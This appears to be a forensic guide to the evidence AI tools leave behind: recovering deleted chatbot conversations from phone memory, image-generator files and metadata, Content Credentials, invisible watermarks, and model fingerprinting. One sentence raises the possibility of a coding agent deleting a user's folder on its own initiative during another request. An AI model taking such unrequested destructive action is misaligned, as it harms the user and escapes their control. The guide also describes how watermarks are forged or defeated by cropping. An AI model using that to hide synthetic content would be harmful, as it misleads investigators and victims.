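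A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number. The app keeps the conversation's token numbers in a buffer, an area of memory for temporary data. The model also computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each token. To generate the next token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter most, then combines their values. The app stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid the delay of recomputing them for each new token.

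The researchers first studied an app named Iris, which saved no chats to the phone's storage. Its cache grew from 7.71 to 19.48 megabytes during a conversation. When the researchers pressed the button for a new chat, the app discarded its reference to the cache but left the numbers in memory, where they would stay until a new conversation overwrote them.

ORISA takes a copy of the app's memory and its stored files, then works in five steps:

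1. It finds the model file that matches the model details in memory. The token numbers mean nothing without the right model's vocabulary.
2. It finds the token buffer and converts the numbers back into text. If the app has cleared its reference to the buffer, ORISA searches memory for a long run of numbers that are valid in that vocabulary.
3. It finds the key-value cache and checks each entry against the position of the corresponding token.
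4. It adds older entries that the model could no longer use, and rearranges the cache so that a new session will treat them as current.
5. It loads the model, tokens and cache into a new session on another computer, where an investigator can ask the model questions.

The older entries in the fourth step exist because a model can use only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window). The researchers tested all 60 combinations of ten apps, three models and two window sizes (256 and 512 tokens). They filled each conversation with invented project notes until it exceeded 1,000 tokens, deleted it in the app, and copied the memory.

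ORISA recovered every token and cache entry inside the window in all 60 tests. From beyond the window, it recovered an average of about a third of the tokens and a third of the cache (38 and 33 per cent in the full results, but about 33 and 39 per cent in the abstract). The share of tokens recovered from beyond the window ranged from 16 to 24 per cent with the smaller window and from 37 to 74 per cent with the larger one. Results from such short windows may not predict what would survive from a long conversation.

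The text from the second step is a record of the conversation that another examiner can check against the same memory copy. It contains the user's prompts, the model's replies and any hidden instructions from the app, so the examiner has to separate these before attributing words to the suspect. One recovered text included a character description that the researchers had typed into the app's settings and the app had passed to the model as an instruction.

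Answers from the revived session are new output. The researchers asked revived sessions 450 questions, 300 about notes they had given the model and 150 about details they had never mentioned. The sessions failed on 9 of the 300 and invented answers to 26 of the 150, including a client passphrase, "DEBUG-ON-2025". Somebody investigating a fraud might get the name of a victim who does not exist.

The original sessions had made the same number of mistakes of each kind. Xu and colleagues conclude that investigators can treat the revived session's answers as credible evidence of what the original model would have produced. But a faithful copy will also invent things if the original model did, so the answers are not reliable evidence of what the suspect typed. It is safest to use them as leads and check each one against the recovered text or another source. The researchers also warn that an investigator's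 questions may influence later answers, so the investigator can return the session to its original state before asking a new one.

In another test, the researchers supplied an average of 94 invented facts, of which only 27 were still inside the original window. The revived sessions correctly listed an average of 46, about half of those supplied. The researchers describe this as retaining 169.6 per cent of the original knowledge, measured against the 27 facts still in the window.

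ORISA works only if the app is still running when the police copy its memory. Restarting the phone ends the app's process, and Android may also close an app in the background to free memory. The researchers used a Google Pixel 6 that was rooted, giving them full administrative control. On an ordinary locked phone, police would need a commercial tool or an undisclosed security flaw to copy the memory.

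### Image generators and their training files

Neither Murtuza nor Jeong and colleagues tested a program that runs an image model on the user's own computer. No peer-reviewed study seems to measure what the popular Stable Diffusion programs leave behind after deletion. CCL, a British forensics company, describes a study by Dstl, the UK government's defence laboratory, of traces in Chrome and Windows 10, but it covered only four online services, Craiyon, DALL·E 2, Dream by WOMBO and DreamStudio. An examiner who relies on a local program's files can install the same version on a clean computer and check when it creates or changes them.

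ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, has separate folders for input pictures, output pictures and models, according to its package files for the operating system FreeBSD. The input folder may contain the ordinary photograph from which somebody made a fake, and the output folder may contain the result. Matching timestamps would support a connection between the two, especially if the output file also contains the prompt. One of the model folders is for LoRAs, small fine-tunes that can teach an image model to reproduce a particular person's face.

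Image programs often run from a command window, so the command history may show when and how the user started them. Their logs can add start times, error messages and the names of models. AUTOMATIC1111, another popular program for Stable Diffusion, also saves the prompt and settings in a text file. It overwrites them with each new picture, so the file may describe only the operator's last request.

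Windows keeps small copies of pictures in a thumbnail cache so that it can display folders quickly. *Windows Forensics*, a set of UMass Amherst course notes, demonstrates how to extract a picture from this cache. A thumbnail can remain after the user deletes the original, but it is usually too small for detailed examination and may lack the original file's name. It shows that the picture was probably once on the computer or a connected drive, but not that a model on that computer made it.

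Someone who fine-tunes an image model may leave behind a folder of pictures, a text file describing each one, and several unfinished versions of the model. Some training programs also write the picture folder's name, the number of pictures and the start time into the finished model file. If the operator deleted the pictures but kept the model, these details can link it to a particular training run, although the model's creator can remove or change them.

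TRACE, a free collection tool documented in August 2026, gathers files from 26 kinds of AI software. It collects the training logs of Unsloth, a program for fine-tuning models, and files from the folder where Hugging Face's software stores downloaded models. It omits the model files themselves to keep the collection small, so an examiner who may need to test a model still needs a full disk image.

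Investigators who suspect that a model was trained on illegal images can't generate pictures to find out, because the results might be illegal too. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, a February 2026 proposal, combines several checks that produce no pictures, including inspection of the model's internal numbers. The method has not yet been tested in controlled experiments, so it is not ready to support a finding in court.

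### Evidence that a program ran

If the operator has deleted the program and all its files, Windows may still have traces of its use. Murtuza points to Prefetch files, which Windows creates to make programs start faster. They can show that LM Studio or Ollama ran even without the programs' own logs. ADFIR's *Method for automated collection of digital evidence* (2025), from an EU-funded Slovak project, catalogues other Windows traces, including the list of recently opened documents and ShellBags, which record the folders a user has viewed.

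| Trace | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prefetch file | A program ran, how many times, and its most recent run times | Does not identify the user; Windows discards old files |
| UserAssist registry entries | A particular Windows account opened a program from the desktop | Usually omits programs started by typing a command |
| Application Compatibility Cache | A program file was at a particular location | On recent versions of Windows, does not reliably show that it ran |
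| Shortcut files and recent documents | An account opened a particular file | Do not contain the file itself |
| ShellBags | An account viewed a folder, perhaps on an external drive | Do not show which files the user opened |
| Command history | The exact commands that a user typed | The user can clear it |

None of these shows what the operator asked a model to do, but they can contradict a suspect's account. If a suspect claims never to have used an image generator, a Prefetch file that records several runs of one is hard to explain. A shortcut to a deleted picture may also show its former location and name, and an examiner can compare that name with the names of pictures that victims received.

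The command history needs more care if the operator used a coding agent, an AI tool that can write programs and run commands by itself. IRFlow's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, a guide for investigators, explains that these tools' histories can include prompts, replies, commands and the folders in which the agent worked. Staeves and colleagues distinguish the tools available to an AI system from traces of their use, because a tool's presence shows only what the system might have done. If an agent deleted a folder of pictures, its history may show whether the operator told it to or it did so while carrying out another request.

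## Reading the marks and metadata in a file

A picture that an examiner finds on a seized device, or that a victim saves from a chat, may itself contain information about how somebody made it. Some of this is in the metadata, the data that a program stores in a file beside the content, and some is in the pixels. A sensible order of inspection, on a copy of the original file, is:

1. Visible logos and labels.
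2. Ordinary metadata, such as the camera, the time or an image generator's settings.
3. Content Credentials, which are signed metadata about the file's origin.
4. Invisible watermarks, using the detector of each company whose tools might have made the file.

The last step usually means uploading the file to a company that may keep it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, zero data retention is not available for the company's checks. Nobody should upload suspected child abuse imagery to a detector.

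A visible logo takes seconds to check. In March 2026, X users shared pictures of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran, and PolitiFact noticed that some had the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model, in the corner. But anyone can add a logo or crop it out. OpenAI lets users request a visible watermark in the prompt, and treats it as separate from its machine-readable marks.

### What image programs write into a file

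Programs that run an image model on the user's own computer often save the prompt and settings inside each picture. ComfyUI adds two blocks of text to every PNG file. The first, named "prompt", records what ran, including the user's words, the model, any LoRAs and the seed (explained below). The second, named "workflow", records everything on the user's screen, including components the user had switched off.

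Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, collected 2.49 million image attachments from ten Discord servers popular with people who make AI images (Marshall, *API Keys Leaking in PNG Metadata of AI Images*). About 6 per cent of the attachments (159,752) contained ComfyUI data.

| Found in the ComfyUI data | Pictures | Possible use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Path to a home folder, with the computer login name | 7,477 | Compare with the login name on a seized computer |
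| Instructions to a language model, private notes or a model's reasoning | 5,782 | May help show intent |
| Working access key | 681 | A provider can trace it to an account |
| Google Drive link | 169 | Google has the account that shared the file |

One file path contained the login name of someone who had trained a LoRA and the name of the person whose likeness it reproduced. Some pictures contained GPS coordinates from a phone photograph the user had given the program as input. Those coordinates show where the photograph was taken, which may be the victim's home rather than the operator's.

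The survey covered people who share their pictures openly, so it can't show how often an operator who is trying to hide leaves such data. Many platforms also remove metadata from uploads. However, Marshall found no setting in ComfyUI's desktop version to turn the data off. If a picture in ComfyUI's output folder lacks this data, something probably removed it.

An examiner who finds an incriminating prompt only in the workflow block can't assume that the prompt produced the picture, because it may belong to a component that never ran. Neither block is signed, so anyone can edit the text or copy it into another file.

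### Regenerating a picture from its seed

An examiner can sometimes test whether the generation data belongs to the picture by using the data to generate the picture again. Most open-weight image models start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. The program computes the noise from a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same noise. With the same model and settings, the result is the same picture or one very close to it. ComfyUI saves the data so that people who download a picture can reproduce it.

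For this test, the examiner needs the exact model file and any LoRAs, the prompt, the seed, the sampler (the method of removing noise), the number of steps, the picture size and any input photograph. ComfyUI records the model's file name, but a different file may have the same name. A different graphics chip or software version can also change small details in the picture. The test rarely works for commercial models, because the provider controls the software and may have retired the version used.

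A near match is strong evidence that the recorded settings produced the picture, since a different seed normally gives a visibly different composition. To check this, the examiner can generate perhaps 100 pictures with other seeds and a few related models, and measure how closely the best one matches the original picture. The test is weak for face swaps and other edits of an existing photograph, because most of the result comes from the photograph, whichever seed or model the operator used.

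A near match doesn't identify the operator, because anyone who downloaded the file could run the same settings. Even settings found on a suspect's computer may have come from a picture that somebody else posted. A failed match proves little, since one missing setting can cause it. Examiners can't use this test when the result would be illegal, and regenerating an intimate fake of a real person creates another one.

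### Content Credentials

Content Credentials include a signed record, called a manifest, whose digital signature makes later changes detectable. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

To sign a picture, the generator lists facts about it, such as the tool and the time, and computes a hash of the picture. It signs the list and the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. It then attaches a certificate that names the signer and contains the matching public key.

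A checking program recomputes the hash and uses the public key to test the signature. It also looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of recognised authorities. OpenAI's service returns one of four results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Trusted | The hash and signature are correct, and a recognised authority vouches for the signer |
| Valid | The hash and signature are correct, but no recognised authority vouches for the signer |
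| Invalid | A check failed, so the manifest is not reliable evidence |
| Not present | The file has no manifest |

OpenAI's service reports that it detected OpenAI credentials only if the manifest is trusted or valid, lists OpenAI as the issuer and records that AI generated the content. The service may also give the model and the time of generation to the second, which could help police narrow a search of the company's logs.

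A correct signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the manifest and that neither the manifest nor the picture has changed since, but not that the manifest was true. Starling Lab's *Comfy C2PA Signer* (2025) describes an add-on that lets ComfyUI users sign their own pictures and declare that AI made them, which models they used and who the author was. The author's name is no more reliable than the person who signed. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard, so Content Credentials alone do not show that AI made a picture.

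Like a screenshot, resizing the picture or converting the file can break or remove the credentials, which is why some providers also use watermarks.

### How an invisible watermark works

A watermark is a signal that a provider builds into content for a matching detector to read. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google marks pictures. One neural network, the encoder, makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and another, the decoder, looks for those changes. During training, a program crops, compresses or otherwise alters marked and unmarked pictures, and the networks learn from the decoder's errors. A limit on visible changes keeps the encoder from spoiling the picture.

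The encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image model. The decoder gives each picture a score, and the picture counts as marked if the score is above a threshold. The decoder can also read a payload, a string of bits that might indicate which model or company made the picture. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, can hide 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

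Some other systems detect a mark by counting how many bits match a known code. *The Stable Signature* (2023) uses this test. It assumes that each bit the decoder reads from an unmarked picture has an even chance of matching. The probability that at least m of n bits match by chance is then

P = [C(n, m) + C(n, m + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n.

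If a detector requires at least 41 matching bits in a 48-bit code, about one unmarked picture in 3.2 million would pass, because 87,825,941 of the roughly 281 trillion possible strings match that many. With a threshold of 45, about one in 15 billion would pass. *Towards Effective User Attribution for Latent Diffusion Models via Watermark-Informed Blending* (2024) reports 99 per cent detection of a 48-bit mark on unedited pictures, at a calculated false positive rate of one in 100 billion.

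Chance matches become more likely if the provider gives each customer a different code. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) describes comparing the picture with every customer's code and choosing the closest. With a million customers and a threshold of 41, an unmarked picture would have about a 27 per cent chance of matching an innocent customer. At a threshold of 45, the chance falls to about one in 15,000.

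These calculations can be too optimistic because, as Gowal and colleagues note, the decoded bits usually don't behave like fair coins. Their method instead runs the decoder on many unmarked pictures and counts how many score at least as high as the disputed one. If none of 9,999 does, the reported probability is one in 10,000. An expert who quotes a much smaller figure should explain which assumptions produced it.

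### Which detector covers which tools

Each company's detector looks mainly for the marks of that company's tools, so an examiner may have to try several. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, compared the main detectors in September 2026.

Kohli and Richardson (2025) report in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Google had marked over 20 billion items with SynthID since 2023. OpenAI adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026 and opened a public checking page, as it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal.

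| Company | Tools covered | Marks | Public detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google's AI tools | SynthID since 2023; C2PA on pictures from Nano Banana Pro since November 2025 | In the Gemini app for pictures since 20 November 2025, and later for audio and video |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, Codex and the API | C2PA on pictures since 2024; SynthID on pictures since 19 May 2026 and on audio since 31 July 2026 | Pictures since 19 May 2026, audio since 31 July, and now PDFs |
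| Meta | Meta's AI tools, including Muse Image | Content Seal | Pictures, audio and video since summer 2026 |
| ByteDance | TikTok, CapCut, Dreamina, Hypic and Pippit | C2PA and its own watermark | Pictures and video since summer 2026 |

The dates help an examiner interpret a negative result. A ChatGPT picture from April 2026 would have no SynthID watermark, and a screenshot of it would have no C2PA data either. In September, OpenAI's detector could not check video files.

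### The Mitch McConnell hoax

Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky went into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June 2026 and then largely disappeared from public view. A picture posted on X on 7 July appeared to show him on life support. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, which had survived as people shared screenshots on Reddit and X.

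Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, ran the picture through OpenAI's detector for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. The detector found a watermark showing that the picture came from one of OpenAI's tools, although Google invented the watermarking technology. Payne also noticed tangled tubes and a blurred hand, and found no credible news reports that McConnell was on life support. None of this shows which OpenAI customer made the picture or whether that customer posted it.

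A few days later, some X users made the opposite accusation, that a photograph released on 12 July was AI-generated. It showed McConnell in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. McCullough (2026) consulted several digital forensics experts for *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, and they found no evidence that the photograph was AI-generated. A watermark detector could not have shown that it was real, because many image generators leave no watermark. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its articles on fake pictures but advises against relying on it alone.

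### Edited pictures and forged marks

Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs with SynthID-O and applied 30 kinds of everyday change, including crops, rotations, filters and compression. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of unmarked photographs on average, even after the most severe changes. The detector found 99.98 per cent of the marked photographs after changes of random strength and 99.72 per cent after the most severe ones. The best other method found 90.62 and 83.37 per cent, respectively.

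These are Google's own figures for the partner version, and the public detectors may use different thresholds. The test covered ordinary editing, not determined attempts to remove the mark, and Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible. OpenAI described its checker's errors as rare but gave no rate.

Reuters got much worse results when it tested Meta's detector, in a report that GDN Online reprinted. The detector recognised all 40 original Muse Image pictures, but missed 55 per cent of them after reporters cropped them to between a third and half of their original size. Meta responded that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. The EBU has also seen Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a picture made with Google's AI.

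A forged mark can make a picture appear to come from a service that never produced it. *Reject and Report* (2026) measured how often a detector accepted forgeries of a research watermark, not SynthID. Without a defence, it accepted between 75 and 99 per cent, depending on the test. With the paper's own defence, it accepted 1.4 per cent in one of those tests and raised an alert for 94.3 per cent. With an older defence, it accepted more than half in every test.

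In a disputed case, the investigator has good reason to ask the provider for a second check. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a provider could store a short numerical summary of each picture it generates, and accept a mark only if the marked picture also resembles one of those summaries. Storage costs and false matches grow with the database, so the provider would have to delete old summaries after a while.

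### What a detected or missing mark is worth

Gowal and colleagues found that the detector flagged 99.98 per cent of marked pictures and 0.1 per cent of unmarked ones, so it is about 1,000 times as likely to flag a marked picture. This figure is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a finding is under two rival explanations. A ratio of 1,000 is strong evidence that the picture came from the service, provided that nobody forged the mark. However, an examiner who screened 10,000 unmarked pictures at that threshold would get about ten false alarms.

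OpenAI says its detector looks for signs that its tools processed a file, so a genuine photograph may have a mark because somebody used ChatGPT to brighten it. A mark therefore does not show that the whole scene is invented.

A missing mark is much weaker evidence about whether a picture is real than a detected one. Suppose that 30 per cent of the AI-generated pictures in circulation have a readable mark. The detector would then find nothing in 70 per cent of AI-generated pictures and in 99.9 per cent of real ones. The likelihood ratio is about 0.7, so a missing mark lowers the odds that a picture is AI-generated by only about 30 per cent. The true share of AI-generated pictures with a readable mark is unknown, and will be lower in cases involving open-weight models.

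A missing mark is more informative when the question is narrow. If a witness claims to have downloaded a file directly from ChatGPT last week, but the file has neither Content Credentials nor a watermark, the investigator should ask why. The explanation may be innocent, because OpenAI says coverage varies by product, model and file type.

### From a marked file to an account

A watermark could identify a customer if the provider put an account number in the payload. Gowal and colleagues discuss using payloads to distinguish companies that share the system, but do not say whether Google encodes the accounts of its own users. OpenAI says its detector does not identify who created a file, and tells developers not to infer an account or a prompt from the result. Anthropic's new text watermark does not encode the customer's identity or the prompt, according to InfoQ (2026).

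Connecting a marked file to an account therefore usually depends on the provider's records. Police can give the provider the file, and the model and time from any Content Credentials, and ask it to look for a matching output. The picture alone may not be enough, because the output may have expired and OpenAI expects requests to name the account. The account that first posted the picture, or an access key in the picture's metadata, may lead investigators to the provider account.

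### Marking laws in the EU and California

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic pictures, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. Very short text is exempt, according to Information Age. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gave providers with systems already on the EU market another four months (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

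That grace period ended on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the same day, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The operator of an illegal nudify site has little reason to comply with the marking rule, so investigators can expect marks mainly from established companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to the EU's code of practice on marking.

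California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and audio from generators with more than a million monthly users. As amended in 2025, it requires providers to offer a free detection tool and include hidden data in their output from 2 August 2026. Where technically feasible, this data must include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The identifier could help a provider find the matching record in its logs, but the public tool must not reveal personal information. From 1 January 2027 the law also forbids large online platforms from knowingly removing this data from uploads, so more files should reach investigators with their metadata intact.

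## Identifying the model behind an image or video from its statistical traces

Many pictures an investigator receives have no metadata, Content Credentials or watermark, especially if the operator used an open-weight model or somebody took a screenshot. The pixels may still contain a faint statistical pattern left by the generator, called a model fingerprint. Examiners have matched photographs to individual cameras in a similar way for about twenty years. A match with a generator can narrow down the tools an operator might have used, or contradict a claim about where a picture came from.

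### Why generators leave patterns

Most current image models first generate a small grid of numbers, which a neural network called a decoder then expands into pixels. In Stable Diffusion XL, a popular open-weight model, each cell of the grid becomes a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The decoder applies the same arithmetic across the whole picture, so any quirk in that arithmetic leaves a repeating pattern, usually too faint to see. Another model's decoder has different weights, so it leaves a different pattern.

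Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, trained a small neural network to identify which generator made a picture. From a single 64-by-64-pixel patch, 0.4 per cent of a typical test picture, the network picked the right generator out of 25 in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for guessing. It still got 46 per cent of whole pictures right when the researchers filtered out the coarser half of the detail, but only 14 per cent when they filtered out the finer half. The trace is therefore mostly fine local texture, which JPEG compression discards first.

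Related models leave similar traces. The network was trained without information about which generators had a common origin, yet it grouped HiDream with the Flux models, whose autoencoder (the decoder and a matching encoder) HiDream reuses. A fingerprint may therefore identify a component that several models share.

It is also unclear how much of the trace comes from a model's weights and how much from settings such as the number of steps. Livne and colleagues did not test this, and a classifier might identify the model less reliably if the operator used unusual settings.

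### The method borrowed from camera identification

A camera sensor has tiny manufacturing flaws that affect every photograph in the same way. In 2006 Lukas and colleagues showed that this pattern can identify an individual camera, and Goljan and colleagues refined the method in 2009. It has four steps:

1. **Residual.** A filter F smooths the picture I, which removes faint noise and some detail. Subtracting the smoothed version from the original leaves the residual, N(I) = I − F(I).
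2. **Fingerprint.** Each residual contains the constant pattern K and some leftover detail e, which differs from picture to picture, so N(I₁) = K + e₁, N(I₂) = K + e₂ and so on. The average of n residuals is K + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. If the leftovers are unrelated, their average shrinks in proportion to the square root of n.
3. **Correlation.** A program multiplies the disputed picture's residual by the fingerprint, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. If the residual contains the pattern, the products mostly have the same sign and the sum is large. Otherwise they tend to cancel out. The program repeats this with the fingerprint shifted to every possible position, so it can also match a simple crop.
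4. **Score.** The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) is the square of the highest correlation divided by the average square of the correlations elsewhere. Examiners generally treat a PCE above 60 as a match.

If the pattern changes a pixel by one brightness level and the leftover detail typically changes it by ten, the pattern is invisible in one residual. Averaging the residuals of 400 pictures shrinks the leftover detail to about half a level, so the pattern stands out. A correlation peak eight times the typical correlation elsewhere would give a PCE of 64, just over the threshold.

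According to *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026), Marra and colleagues applied the method in 2019 to generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. Pictures correlated clearly with their own generator's fingerprint and hardly at all with those of other generators. For two GANs, the researchers reported scores of 0.990 and 0.998, where 1 means that every matching picture scores higher than every non-matching one. In 2023, Corvi and colleagues extended the work to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Most of these models also left regular patterns, but the patterns were subtler, and identifying the exact model was much less reliable.

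### AI pictures that matched innocent smartphones

Klier and Baier tested the camera method on ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4, and on 22 smartphones of 17 models. They made a separate fingerprint for each picture size they requested from each generator, using only three pictures for each. Earlier tests had shown that adding more made little difference. The table gives the median PCE when they compared other pictures with these fingerprints, first whole and then cropped to the central 512 by 512 pixels.

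| Fingerprint | Pictures compared with it | Whole picture | Centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly Image 4 | Firefly, same size | 60,605 | 3,414 |
| | Firefly, other sizes | 32 | 23 |
| | ChatGPT 5 | 52 | 22 |
| | Smartphone photographs | 34 | 22 |
| ChatGPT 5 | ChatGPT 5, same size | 549,325 | 85,060 |
| | ChatGPT 5, other sizes | 34 | 22 |
| | Firefly | 28 | 22 |
| | Smartphone photographs | 36 | 22 |

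A correct match at the right size scored hundreds or thousands of times the threshold, but at the wrong size, pictures from the same generator scored no higher than phone photographs. When a user asks for a different picture size, an AI model changes the shape of its small grid rather than cropping a finished picture. An examiner therefore needs reference pictures at the disputed picture's original size. That size may be hard to establish after a social network has resized the picture, although its proportions can help.

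Klier and Baier compared the AI pictures with the phones' fingerprints. Every ChatGPT picture scored above 60 against every phone, as did 61 per cent of the Firefly comparisons. An examiner following the usual rule would have wrongly concluded that a phone had taken these pictures. The false matches came from an anomaly in the corner of the AI pictures, and they all disappeared when the researchers used only the centre of each picture.

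Klier and Baier warn that somebody could generate an incriminating picture and use the standard check to blame an innocent phone owner. A report that links a picture to a suspect's phone should therefore give the PCE and state whether the examiner cropped the picture. They tested only 150 AI pictures, with phones from a 2021 collection, and call for larger studies. Earlier work had found false matches between phones of the same model or brand, especially in portrait photographs that the phone's software had heavily processed.

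### Four ways to find the source

Researchers have since developed methods that work better across picture sizes or need fewer reference pictures. Which methods an examiner can use depends mainly on what is available from the suspected generators.

| Method | What the examiner needs | When it is most useful | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Dozens or hundreds of pictures from each candidate | Sorting pictures among many known generators | May confidently name the wrong generator if the true one is missing |
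| Reconstruction | The candidate model's autoencoder | Testing one suspected open-weight model | Cannot separate models that share an autoencoder |
| Frequency analysis | Preferably many pictures from one source | Examining a folder of outputs | Resizing and compression can disturb the pattern |
| Reference retrieval | A few pictures from each candidate | Checking a new or rare generator | Accuracy depends heavily on the chosen references |

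#### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns the differences between generators from labelled examples. Livne and colleagues' method, Raw-Patch Attribution, divides a picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, scores each square for every candidate generator and averages the scores. Because it scores the squares separately, it can handle pictures of different sizes without retraining. It needs only the picture, not the generator's files or the prompt.

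The method named the right source for 98.9 per cent of pictures in DRAGON, a collection from 25 recent generators. This test was easier than real casework because DRAGON's creators gave every generator the same captions and used default settings. The method got 95.0 per cent right on OpenFake, which other people had compiled from internet pictures made by 27 generators. The researchers also ran four older methods, the best of which got 62.0 per cent right on DRAGON and 57.3 per cent on OpenFake. In about 85 per cent of its mistakes, the newer method confused closely related models, such as two fine-tunes of SDXL.

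The main tests used 750 training pictures per generator, but using 75 instead reduced accuracy on DRAGON by only 2.5 percentage points. An examiner can also add generators later. After the researchers added ten to a classifier trained on 17, its accuracy was 85.1 per cent on the new ones and fell from 95.8 to 93.3 per cent on the original 17.

#### Reconstruction through a candidate model

If investigators find an open-weight model on a seized computer, they can test a disputed picture against the model's autoencoder. *AEDR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) passes the picture through the autoencoder twice and measures how much it changes each time. A picture from that model has already been through the decoder, so both passes change it by about the same small amount. A picture from elsewhere changes more on the first pass than on the second, because the first pass pulls it towards what the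 decoder normally produces.

The test uses the ratio t = L₁ / L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the average squared differences between the pixels before and after the first and second passes. If both are 0.0004, t is 1 and the picture probably came from the model. If L₁ is 0.0020 and L₂ is 0.0004, t is 5 and it probably didn't. The researchers then multiply t by a measure of how uniform the picture is, because a plain sky is easier to reconstruct than foliage. They set the cut-off using 500 pictures known to come from the model.

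In tests of which of two models had made a picture, AEDR was right 95.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.4 and 50.3 per cent for two earlier reconstruction methods. Chance would give 50 per cent. AEDR's average fell to 82.9 per cent for Kandinsky 2.1, which rounds the numbers in its grid to a fixed list of values. In that model's worst pairing, with Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy was 75.7 per cent, but the test wrongly attributed 215 of 500 Stable Diffusion pictures to Kandinsky, a false positive rate of 43 per cent.

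The method requires the model's autoencoder, which owners of commercial models rarely release. It also can't distinguish between models that share an autoencoder, and about ten of DRAGON's 25 generators use SDXL's. A genuine photograph edited with such a model would probably also look like a match.

#### Frequency analysis

A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine ripples. A pattern that repeats every few pixels produces a peak at the corresponding frequency. Corvi and colleagues averaged the residuals of 1,000 pictures per model to make the peaks of diffusion models visible. Averaging suits cases where police have a folder of outputs that all came from one generator. The peaks are also easier to explain in court than a neural network's scores.

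Accuracy varies widely between methods. Yao and Juarez (2026), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, tested seven such methods on faces from 12 generators. The best identified the right generator for 95 per cent of unaltered pictures and the worst for 27 per cent. The two weakest, both from Corvi and colleagues, came from work on telling real pictures from generated ones rather than identifying the generator.

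#### Reference retrieval

Retrieval methods compare the disputed picture with a small library of examples from known sources and report the closest match. The examiner can cover a new generator by adding a few of its pictures to the library, and can show a court the examples that produced the match. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues) describes one such method, LIDA. It uses only the three least significant of the eight binary digits that store each colour value. These three digits hold little of the visible scene.

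With ten examples from each source, LIDA's closest match was right 54.0 per cent of the time among eight generators and real photographs, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. When Livne and colleagues tested it on their two collections, its accuracy was only 24.0 and 17.7 per cent. Those collections contain more generators, many of them closely related, so high accuracy on an older collection may be a poor guide to accuracy on current tools.

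The choice of example pictures from each generator can matter as much as the method. Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026), in *Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution*, used CLIP, a general-purpose image-recognition model, to compare pictures from ten generators. They named the right source for 67 per cent of pictures with ten randomly chosen examples per generator, and for 85 per cent when the examples showed the same kind of subject, such as faces for a face. With 100 of these, the figure rose to 95.7 per cent. An examiner who can find only one or two examples gets better results, where the law allows, by having each suspected generator make a picture from a description of the disputed one.

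Subject matter can also mislead a trained classifier. If its examples from one generator are mostly portraits and those from another mostly landscapes, it may learn to tell portraits from landscapes instead of learning the generators' traces. *ImageAttributionBench* (2026) criticises older test collections for their outdated generators and limited variety of subjects. Giving every generator the same captions, as DRAGON does, makes the test fairer.

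### Closed-set and open-set tests

Closed-set attribution chooses from a fixed list of generators. If the operator used a generator that isn't on the list, the method will wrongly name one that is. Open-set attribution can also return "none of these", usually by giving each image a confidence score and rejecting the image if the score falls below a threshold. The 98.9 and 95.0 per cent figures for Raw-Patch Attribution are closed-set results.

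For an open-set test, Livne and colleagues trained their network on 17 of the 27 OpenFake generators and kept the other ten hidden, repeating this with five random splits. The network's AU-OSCR score was 0.875, where 1 is perfect. This score combines how often the network names known generators correctly with how often it wrongly accepts unknown ones, across all thresholds. Results differed widely between generators. The next table shows how often the network rejected pictures from hidden generators at a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of pictures from known ones.

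| Hidden generator | Pictures correctly rejected |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| Juggernaut, a fine-tune of SDXL | 18% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

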